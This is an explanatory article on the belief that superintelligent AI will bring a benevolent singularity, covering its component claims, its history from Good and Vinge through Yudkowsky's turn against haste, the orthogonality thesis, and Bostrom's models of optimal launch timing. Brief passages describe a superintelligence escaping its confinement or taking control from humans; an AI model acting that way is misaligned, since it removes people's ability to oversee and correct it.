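# The belief that advanced AI will bring a benevolent singularity, and the divisions over it

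## What does the belief claim, and who holds it?

Some of the people who build, fund and write about artificial intelligence believe that it will soon far exceed human intelligence, and that this will be among the best things ever to happen. They usually call this change the singularity, a period in which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so fast that people can no longer use past experience to predict what comes next. A singularity is benevolent if its outcome is very good for humans or, in some versions of the belief, for minds in general.

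Believers differ over what "very good" would include. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a fairly typical list on a podcast in December 2026. Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman expects AI to end the common cold, and perhaps to design nanobots and space elevators. He also expects it to lower prices so much that measured GDP might fall while people live much better.

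A person can expect a singularity without expecting a benevolent one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. His speech, which he published in *Import AI 477* (2026), forecasts both "great wealth and potentially great peril". Some futurists use separate terms for the good and bad outcomes. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, for example, distinguishes a positive singularity from a negative one.

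### Five separate claims

The belief is easier to judge as separate claims. It contains at least five, and a person can accept some without the others.

1. People can build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.
2. They will build it soon.
3. The outcome can be very good.
4. A very good outcome is likely, either by default or with an amount of care that people can actually manage.
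5. Building superintelligence faster makes the outcome better.

Whether and when people can build such a thing are questions about technology. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the question of whether AI will transform society comes before the question of whether it will help or harm, although people tend to skip to the second in public debate. They also divide those who expect a transformation into "strong" believers, who think it inevitable, and "weak" believers, who think it only likely.

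The claim that a very good outcome is *likely* is much stronger than the claim that one is *possible*, which requires only that one good path exists. Believers disagree about what a good outcome depends on. Some think that things will go well if nobody interferes. Others think that they will go well only if developers first solve hard technical problems, and that developers can solve them in time.

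Believers also differ on whom the outcome should be good for. Most mean living people and their descendants. A minority would count the future as a success even if machines eventually took humanity's place. In Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, the writer expects something smarter to replace today's humanity and thinks of these successors as grandchildren, but does not want people to die suddenly along the way.

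The claim about speed compares two paces, so it does not follow from the other claims. Someone confident of a good outcome at any pace could have no preference about speed, and someone who expects superintelligence only in a hundred years could still want it in fifty. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* divides the subject into similar questions: whether human-level AI is possible, when it might come, how large its impact would be, how far people could control it and whether they would benefit. It does not include the question of whether faster development would be better.

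The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, accepts some of these claims and rejects others. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) aims to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide, and describes the matter as urgent. But it adds in a footnote that it would be "tragic" if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems. MIRI therefore accepts that people can build superintelligence, fears that they may do so soon, and thinks the result could be wonderful, but it rejects the idea that going faster helps.

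The call for a shutdown does not come from a general dislike of technology either. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares support nuclear energy and the enhancement of human intelligence, among other things. They make an exception for superintelligent AI because they think building it gambles with the whole species.

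### Three meanings of "singularity"

In an essay that MIRI (2007) published on its blog, Yudkowsky complained that people were conflating three different ideas of the "singularity". Each idea has a moderate version and a strong one.

One idea is accelerating change. New technology speeds up the development of more technology, so each period brings more change than the last, and people who expect change to continue at the pace they have known underestimate what is coming. In the strong version, the growth follows a smooth curve, typically an exponential one. A quantity that doubles every two years, for example, grows 32-fold in ten. If the curve holds, forecasters can use it to estimate when a given technology will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate and puts the singularity in 2045, according to LessWrong, a discussion website that Yudkowsky created.

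The writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" differently, to mean a horizon beyond which nobody can see. On this view, human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and once something smarter takes over, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong version holds that the future will be wholly unpredictable once a mind smarter than every human exists. It relies on an analogy with chess. To know where the computer Deep Blue will move, a person must play at Deep Blue's level, and likewise nobody can know what a mind smarter than every human will do.

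The third idea is the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky associates with the mathematician I. J. Good and with himself. Intelligence produces technology, and if that technology can produce greater intelligence, the cycle can repeat. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers. If *k* is 0.9, a first improvement leads to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 improvements before the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings about 117 improvements, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. The pace in years also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky separately assumed that progress would run at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons.

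The moderate versions support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Suppose someone extends today's trend in computer chips to forecast the year 2099, long after smarter-than-human AI arrives. The forecast is worthless if the future after the AI's arrival is unpredictable, and far too slow if an explosion takes place.

People often don't say which idea of the singularity they mean. LessWrong's writers mostly mean the intelligence explosion. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a research scientist at a leading AI company told Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), "I view it as an event horizon." Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories. Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived, ABC News reported in July (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026), but in December he said humanity was "on the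 eve" of it. No measurement could show which statement was right because, as Sanders notes, there is no agreed threshold.

### Superintelligence, self-improvement, alignment and existential risk

Writers on the subject usually distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but Fisher and Severini use the term for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. Superintelligence is far more capable than that. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is neither AGI nor superintelligence.

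Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them described a similar path to it. In their account, AI tools first speed up human researchers, then handle parts of a project alone while people set the direction, and eventually run whole cycles of research by themselves. If this process speeds up sharply, it becomes an intelligence explosion, but it need not. One of the company researchers thought of self-improvement as gradual and already under way.

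Software is only one of the things such a loop could improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays because each round only requires training a new model, while chip production has the longest because it requires building new factories. An explosion driven by software alone could therefore happen much faster than one that needed all three.

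Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. It is distinct from ability, since a very capable system can still pursue the wrong goal. Alignment is also not enough for a good outcome, because an aligned system will do harm if its owners intend harm. Much of the disagreement over whether a good outcome is likely concerns how hard alignment is and how long it would take.

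An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose all say in what happens. The same people often hope for a benevolent singularity and fear extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, 70% of 1,001 American voters polled agreed with it.

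### The people in the argument

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky defined Singularitarians as people who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work towards it. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, others have since used the word more loosely, even for anyone who predicts a singularity.

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development leads to a better outcome. They include supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022, and entrepreneurs such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) answers the charge that their work will destroy the world.

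Leaders of AI companies, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, promise very large benefits from the systems they are building. Altman now calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and in the same interview asks for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself.

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. AI risk is among their main causes, though they don't all agree on it. In the survey behind *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, effective altruists generally rated it less promising than some other causes.

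The rationalist community grew around LessWrong and related blogs. Its members try to form true beliefs and act on them effectively, and the danger from superintelligence has long been one of their main subjects.

Among outside critics, the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu doubt the forecasts, while the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the ideology they see behind those forecasts.

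These groups overlap a good deal. Yudkowsky wrote the definition of a singularitarian, created the rationalists' main website and now wants a worldwide shutdown. A reader who liked the Mechanize founders' essay reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Many people who work on AI belong to none of the groups. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the public debate represents them. A member of the team said in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the researchers described their greatest worry in their own words, and most did not name an existential threat. In a passage quoted by Tech Brew (2025), the team concluded that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views.

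Only 4% of the people whom O'Donovan and colleagues approached replied to their survey, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own 2023 survey of AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The exact shares may therefore be fairly inaccurate, but thousands of researchers still gave answers that fit none of the famous camps. Tech Brew reported that respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Many people seem to accept the five claims together, though accepting one does not logically require accepting the others.

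Views also differ by workplace. All the researchers from leading AI companies whom Field and colleagues interviewed discussed self-improving AI at work, with encouragement from their superiors. Academics tended to be more sceptical or to have thought about it less, and one doctoral student said that raising such themes could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Only 25 of the 182 researchers the team invited agreed to talk, and the sample was not random, so the contrast is suggestive at best. A professor from China said that people there did not believe in an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money".

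## Where did the belief come from, and why did an early leader turn against speed?

The first people to write about smarter-than-human machines already worried about them. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that once machines began to think, people should at some stage expect them "to take control", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing in the Second World War, described an intelligence explosion in 1959 and published the classic version in 1965.

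### Good and Vinge

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the first ultraintelligent machine would set off the explosion and be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage usually leave out two sentences around it. One is the paper's opening line: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The word "early" makes it a claim about speed. Barrat connects it with the nuclear arms race and the other dangers of the 1960s, which Good hoped better thinking could solve. The other, at the end of the passage, is the condition that the machine will be the last necessary invention only if it is "docile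 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thus did not take obedience for granted, but his condition is circular, since people would have to rely on the machine's advice before they knew how to control it.

Good later changed his mind. In a short autobiography he wrote for an award ceremony in 1998, he said he suspected that "survival" in his opening line should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

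In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. AI was one of four routes he described, along with large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

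Vinge thought the singularity might lead to human extinction, and that extinction might not even be the most frightening possibility. He doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which bans it only lets another get it first. He also didn't believe people could keep a superintelligence confined. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners of guards who think a million times more slowly, so that one day for the guards would give the prisoners the equivalent of about 2,700 years to find a way out.

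He came to doubt his earlier hope that improving human minds would be safer than building new ones. Enhanced people might form a sinister elite, and because humans carry aggression that evolved over millions of years, a mind built from scratch might be kinder. The best he could ask for was that humans become their own successors, and even that future seemed to him too strange to call simply good or evil.

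### Yudkowsky's case for haste

Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the idea as a teenager in 1996 and immediately decided to spend his life bringing about an intelligence explosion. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a series of 2008 essays about his early views, he recalls thinking that intelligence was the most unfairly distributed human advantage and wanting everyone to have more of it. When someone objected that a clever machine might not be moral, he thought the objection was obviously wrong, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics and nobody could explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence must bring "supermorality".

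By 1997 he had turned this into an argument that building superintelligence must be right, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. An action's expected value combines its value if life has a meaning and its value if life has none, each weighted by its probability. He assumed that every action has zero value if life has no meaning, so he ignored that case because it could not favour one action over another. If life does have a meaning, then something truly matters, but philosophers have failed for millennia to find out what. He concluded that people should build a mind clever enough to find out, and that if it then destroyed humanity, that would have to be the right thing to do.

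At first Yudkowsky thought that delay would lead only to individual deaths. He changed his mind around 1997 or 1998, he writes in *Raised in Technophilia*, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build almost anything atom by atom. Others thought that defending against nanotechnological weapons would be easy. Yudkowsky replied that attackers had had the advantage since 1945, and realised that such weapons could kill everyone. He decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, rather than becoming more cautious about technology in general. This gave him a new reason for the plan he already had.

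In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) he set out how to win this race. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesign itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These dates were deadlines for beating more destructive technologies, not estimates of when AI would probably arrive. Volunteers would write the core software, and an industry would grow up around it. The plan called for supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or China.

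He announced the plan on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, a message to the extropians' mailing list. The extropians were a largely libertarian group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Their distrust of authority helps explain why he never proposed the obvious alternative of slowing nanotechnology down.

### The Singularitarian Principles

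*The Singularitarian Principles* bears the same date, though Yudkowsky revised it in April 2001. LessWrong credits the word "singularitarian" to a writer called Mark Plus. An earlier definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky restricted it to people who act to bring one about, and suggested a rough scale. Helping when an opportunity comes up counts for 25%, looking for opportunities for 50%, and planning and creating them for 80%.

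Another principle requires that the singularity be a natural event that people cause with technology. His test was whether people would bring it about by pressing a button or by chanting a spell. Followers could have religious motives as long as these did not affect the engineering. He was strict about this because he expected "loonies" to try to take over the idea. Critics have still called the movement a religion.

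Under the principle of Globalism, the singularity had to be for everyone, but Yudkowsky did not demand altruism. Singularitarians could be "in it for the godhood", as long as godhood was available to all. They could even expect the singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as they accepted dying with the rest. Someone who wanted to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind did not qualify.

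Yudkowsky also thought that a private singularity was unlikely in practice. The forces involved would be so large that ideological differences between humans "wouldn't raise a blip". That is plausible if a superintelligence acts on its own judgement and treats everyone alike. He expected this in 2001, so he had little reason to care who built it. But if a superintelligence does what its owners tell it, their ideology could matter more than anything else.

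In the principle he named Apotheosis, Yudkowsky described the reward as "the prospect of endless growth for every human being". People would grow in mind and in strength of personality, without ageing or dying, and the world's cruelty and poverty would end. He did not promise this. He wrote that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humans and might break them up for their atoms, and that if they did, perhaps they would be right.

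He then described how his views had changed: "There was a point where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". In 2001 he still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether a super-ethical mind would be kind or loving in any sense people would recognise.

Yet he still believed that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the singularity "as fast as possible". He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, that people could only choose which came first, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also opposed banning nanotechnology, partly because he thought rogue states would then develop it in secret and partly because he thought a law against one technology would make it easier to pass laws against AI.

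### How Friendly AI led him to stop

The change began with a small gap in the 1997 argument. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls wondering in 2000 whether some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life had no meaning. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for his new Singularity Institute and would presumably prefer to stay alive. Anyone who felt the same had a reason to oppose Yudkowsky's project and support one that would respect their wish. To remove the conflict, he decided to give the AI a fallback morality in case it failed to discover a true one.

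This was the beginning of Friendly AI, his name for building a machine that has good goals and keeps them. He meant it to repair a plan he still thought sound. But until then he had relied on the machine to find out what was right, so he had never needed to say what "right" meant. Now he had to work out how a programmer could put a morality into code, and he slowly saw how much his earlier plans had left out.

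This took about two more years to affect his views on speed. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what a machine built from them would have done. "I knew I had to stop," he writes. He gives several reasons for not stopping sooner. Researchers who say they are not ready to write code lose status, and he had hated to lose momentum towards something so necessary. Above all, he had known the project could fail but had not really believed it. LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final realisation to 2003.

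His reasoning can be reduced to weighing the risk of a nanotechnological catastrophe before AI arrives against the risk of a bad superintelligence. In an example with invented numbers, hurrying cuts the chance of the catastrophe from 50% to 10%. If every superintelligence is good, hurrying gives a 90% chance of a good future and taking time gives 50%. If a hurried superintelligence turns out well only 5% of the time and a careful one 50% of the time, hurrying gives 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05) and taking time gives 25% (0.5 × 0.5). But if haste only lowers the chance of a good superintelligence from 50% to 45%, hurrying is better again, at 40.5%. A person can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still favour speed, if care does not improve the odds much.

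Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a related difficulty in the comments on the essay. He wrote that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it before building an AI was unlikely to finish first. He also thought that researchers would miss important things if they had no concrete design to study. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads somewhere good. That is a sound point, but it does not address the case Legg described, in which the careful group loses to a careless one.

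Almost everything known about this change of mind comes from Yudkowsky himself, who wrote the essays at least five years later and warned that he did not trust his memory of the details. His surviving documents from 2000 and 2001 do confirm the main points: he was in a hurry, feared nanotechnology and was confident that a superintelligence would be ethical. He also mentioned in a December 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

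The institute changed with him. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up AI, but by 2004 it was publishing his work on what a friendly machine should aim for. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed, roughly, that the machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In a later position statement, the institute declined to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, reasoning that nobody would need to intervene if the outcome were fixed. In December 2012 it sold its name to Singularity University, which Ray Kurzweil had co-founded, and the next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

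Yudkowsky now says he "spent several years as an accelerationist". In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written with Nate Soares, he explains that he hoped to create AI as quickly as possible until he recognised that alignment "didn't come free". Both say they still dream of wonderful transhumanist futures, which they think haste would destroy.

### Does intelligence bring good values with it?

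The philosophical question behind Yudkowsky's change of mind is whether a mind would become good if it became intelligent enough. When he was young, he believed it would. The opposite view, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The "almost" allows for exceptions such as a goal too complicated for a simple mind to represent.

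An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes the older belief look reasonable. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. The man seems irrational, since the day of the week makes no difference to how much pain hurts. If so, goals can be irrational, as well as the means of reaching them. A mind far more rational than any human might then see that some things are worth pursuing, and give up a pointless goal such as making as many paperclips as possible.

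Getting from there to a benevolent superintelligence requires three more assumptions. The first is that there are moral truths that an intelligent enough mind would discover. The second, which Yudkowsky calls moral internalism, is that discovering these truths would move the mind to act on them. The third is that acting on them would be good for humans. Con artists can understand that cheating is wrong and still cheat, which is some evidence against the second assumption, although a defender can answer that con artists are not fully rational. In 2001, Yudkowsky still thought the first two assumptions were probably true, but he had already begun to doubt the third.

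His early argument from chimpanzees fails for a simpler reason, which is that even if understanding ethics takes intelligence, it doesn't follow that intelligence is enough. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he traces his mistake to his unstated assumption that what people mean by "right" is an argument that would compel any possible mind to act.

The orthogonality thesis implies only that nobody can count on AI being good, not that it will be hostile. The Singularity Institute gave a separate reason to expect harm: humans depend on scarce resources that an indifferent machine might use for something else. A reader commenting on Econlib (2016) objected that such a machine would get far more matter and energy from dark matter than from human bodies. Perhaps it would, but that wouldn't give it a reason to leave nearby resources alone.

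The thesis also allows for another kind of optimism, because a mind that can have almost any goal can have a good one, and developers may learn how to give it one. Whether they can do so in time is an engineering question. Yudkowsky, who rejects moral internalism, told the science journalist John Horgan that if it is true and all sufficiently advanced AIs are "inevitably nice", his institute's work was never necessary (Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*).

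### Kurzweil's optimism

Kurzweil never turned against speed. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he called himself a singularitarian, but without Yudkowsky's demand for action. He used the word for someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

Kurzweil's case starts with the amount of computation a dollar buys, which has grown exponentially for more than a century, through several changes of technology from mechanical calculators to microchips. He extended the curve to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he also cited long-run improvements in literacy, poverty and other measures of welfare as evidence that technology makes life better. Both this book and its predecessor discuss serious dangers, including from AI, but he expects people to manage them.

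Yudkowsky told Horgan that he disagreed with nearly every part of this. He regards AI as a software problem, so hardware trends cannot predict when it will arrive. He also does not think outcomes are good by default. Computing power measures what machines can do, but under the orthogonality thesis, a machine's abilities do not indicate its goals. Rising welfare is better evidence that outcomes will be good, but it comes from a period when humans chose the goals.

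Kurzweil's answer to that problem is that people will merge with their machines by connecting their brains to computers. He expects superintelligence to become an extension of human minds and so inherit human values. If he is right, the goals of a separate artificial mind matter much less. But Yudkowsky doubts that the first superhuman minds will come from merging, and compares the idea to building a robotic exoskeleton for a horse. Engineers couldn't begin to build one until a century after the first cars, and a car would still be faster.

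## Does the cost of delay justify building superintelligence sooner?

Yudkowsky stopped favouring haste because he came to think that a hurried superintelligence would probably be bad. But the simplest argument for haste doesn't depend on machines being naturally good. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, then more people will die the longer it takes to build one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked on this argument for more than twenty years, and his conclusion depends on whose lives he counts.

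### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with a much larger loss than today's deaths. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, at roughly 10¹³ and supposed that ten billion people could live around each one. That makes 10²³ people at a time, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He estimated that the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second if the people were minds running on computers powered by the stars.

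Despite numbers like these, Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, at least for total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being and include people who will exist only if others make certain choices. His reason was that delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He wrote that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

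If a good future would last a billion years and be equally valuable in each of them, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so "more than" ten million years is right. The break-even delay is also a little longer if survival is uncertain, because nothing is lost by delaying in the cases where humanity dies out anyway.

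But the figure leaves out the risk of waiting. If wars, pandemics and other dangers had a 0.01% chance of ending humanity each year, a century's wait would cancel out the whole percentage point. Bostrom's comparison therefore shows that safety matters far more than speed to a total utilitarian, but not that anyone should wait millions of years. People have largely taken it that way. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, writers who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from humanity never expanding into space, rather than from expanding late.

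The result is different on a person-affecting view, which counts only the good of people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is bad on this view because of what it does to those people, not because it prevents trillions of others from being born. If nobody alive today will see the benefits of advanced technology, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but one on a similar scale to poverty and disease. If there is even a 1% chance that some living people will survive long enough to enjoy enormously long and rich lives, they have a great deal to gain from the technology arriving early. Someone with this view must weigh the danger of dying of old age against the danger of dying in a catastrophe, and speed may take priority over safety.

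### The surgery model

Bostrom described that balance in words in 2003 and quantified it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Critics had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette with the whole species. He thinks it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive is already going to die.

His first model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it. If it is launched and doesn't kill everyone, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which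 is true for any *x* below 97%.

The 1,400 years account for most of this result. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

A choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it leaves out the most important option, launching later. In the next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Until launch, 1 in 40 people die each year. The best launch date gives people alive today the most expected years of life, counting the years before launch and the 1,400 years that follow a success.

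The solution is a simple rule: launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a success (0.0007), and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, it reaches 19% after eight months.

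| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | at 20% | at 50% | at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand cell. According to the comments on the paper's LessWrong post, a reader who rebuilt the model found that this was a misprint for 31.4. The formula also gives 31.4.

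The waits are longest when safety improves slowly but the starting risk is very high. When safety improves quickly, a short wait removes most of the danger. When it hardly improves, waiting gains little, so launching at once is the best choice in the model unless the danger is extreme. For example, if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice is to launch immediately even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

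Bostrom then changed the assumptions about what people value. With a 50% starting risk that falls 10% a year, the wait under the original assumptions is 9.4 years. If people care 3% less about each later year, it rises to 11.3 years, because centuries of extra life lose most of their value. If life after a success is also twice as good, it drops to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, it is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

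### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom bases his recommendation on a more detailed model, in which waiting reduces risk faster at some stages than at others. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that.

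In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes 10% of it each year until AGI arrives. The best plan is to pause for 3.6 months once AGI exists. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, the best plan is to develop AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years with the finished system and then launch. At his assumed rates, this raises the risk at launch from about 8% to about 10% but brings the launch forward by four years.

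He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then being cautious about using it. But the case for hurrying to AGI relies on a burst of safety progress once it exists, and his rates for that progress are illustrative rather than measured. If researchers learn less from the finished system than he assumes, or cannot contain it while they study it, the years before AGI become more valuable.

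Another version of the model adds safety tests that a dangerous system usually fails. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario with AGI five years away, if the developer does not know the initial risk, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

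He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since nobody controls the launch date. A pause might come too early, drive work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, making progress dangerously sudden when it ended. He thinks it is less risky for a leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions, though he says leads are now only a few months long.

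The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart disease may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old very probably will. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch. He also argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry more. His argument assumes that these people would receive the treatments.

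### A simplified break-even calculation

A rougher calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. It is a simplified example, and it counts only people who are alive now.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If a successful superintelligence would stop all of these deaths at once and a failed one would kill everybody, launching today saves each person with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of failure. If we wait a year, 0.76% of people die first, but the survivors face a lower risk. The delay therefore saves more people on average if it cuts *p* by more than about 0.76% × (1 − *p*).

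If *p* is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points, to below 19.4%. If *p* is 50%, a cut of only 0.4 points is enough. But if *p* is 1%, a year's delay would have to remove three-quarters of the risk. So people who think the danger is small can favour speed without being callous, and even someone who doesn't care about future generations can favour delay if they think the danger is large.

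This test favors delay much more than Bostrom's model does. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay removes two percentage points, more than three times the reduction needed to justify the delay. Bostrom's model supports waiting only eight months in this case, mainly because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate gives people an average of 40 years left, but it is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. Most people are young, so most of today's population will die decades from now. For delays of a few years, the present death rate is the better guide.

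Replacing 2.5% with 0.76% in Bostrom's formula, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the wait in this case from eight months to about eleven years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter than eleven years, because the people alive today will age and die at a higher rate during that time. Even so, a strictly person-affecting view seems to allow a considerably longer wait than the paper's main tables suggest.

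The break-even calculation leaves out future generations and the other disasters that could happen during the wait. It assumes that superintelligence would end death immediately and for everyone. If it prevented only half the deaths, a year's delay would cause half as many deaths. The calculation also counts the death of a 90-year-old and the death of a child as equal losses, although extinction would take far more years of ordinary life from the child. Finally, it assumes that a delay makes AI safer, which many accelerationists deny.

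### What happens if other things count

Many objections on LessWrong concerned Bostrom's leaving out future people. One reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a small chance of its own immortality. Jan Kulveit objected that even living people want things besides years of good life, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not his complete ethics. He thinks it may be part of a sensible mixture and wanted to find out what it implies.

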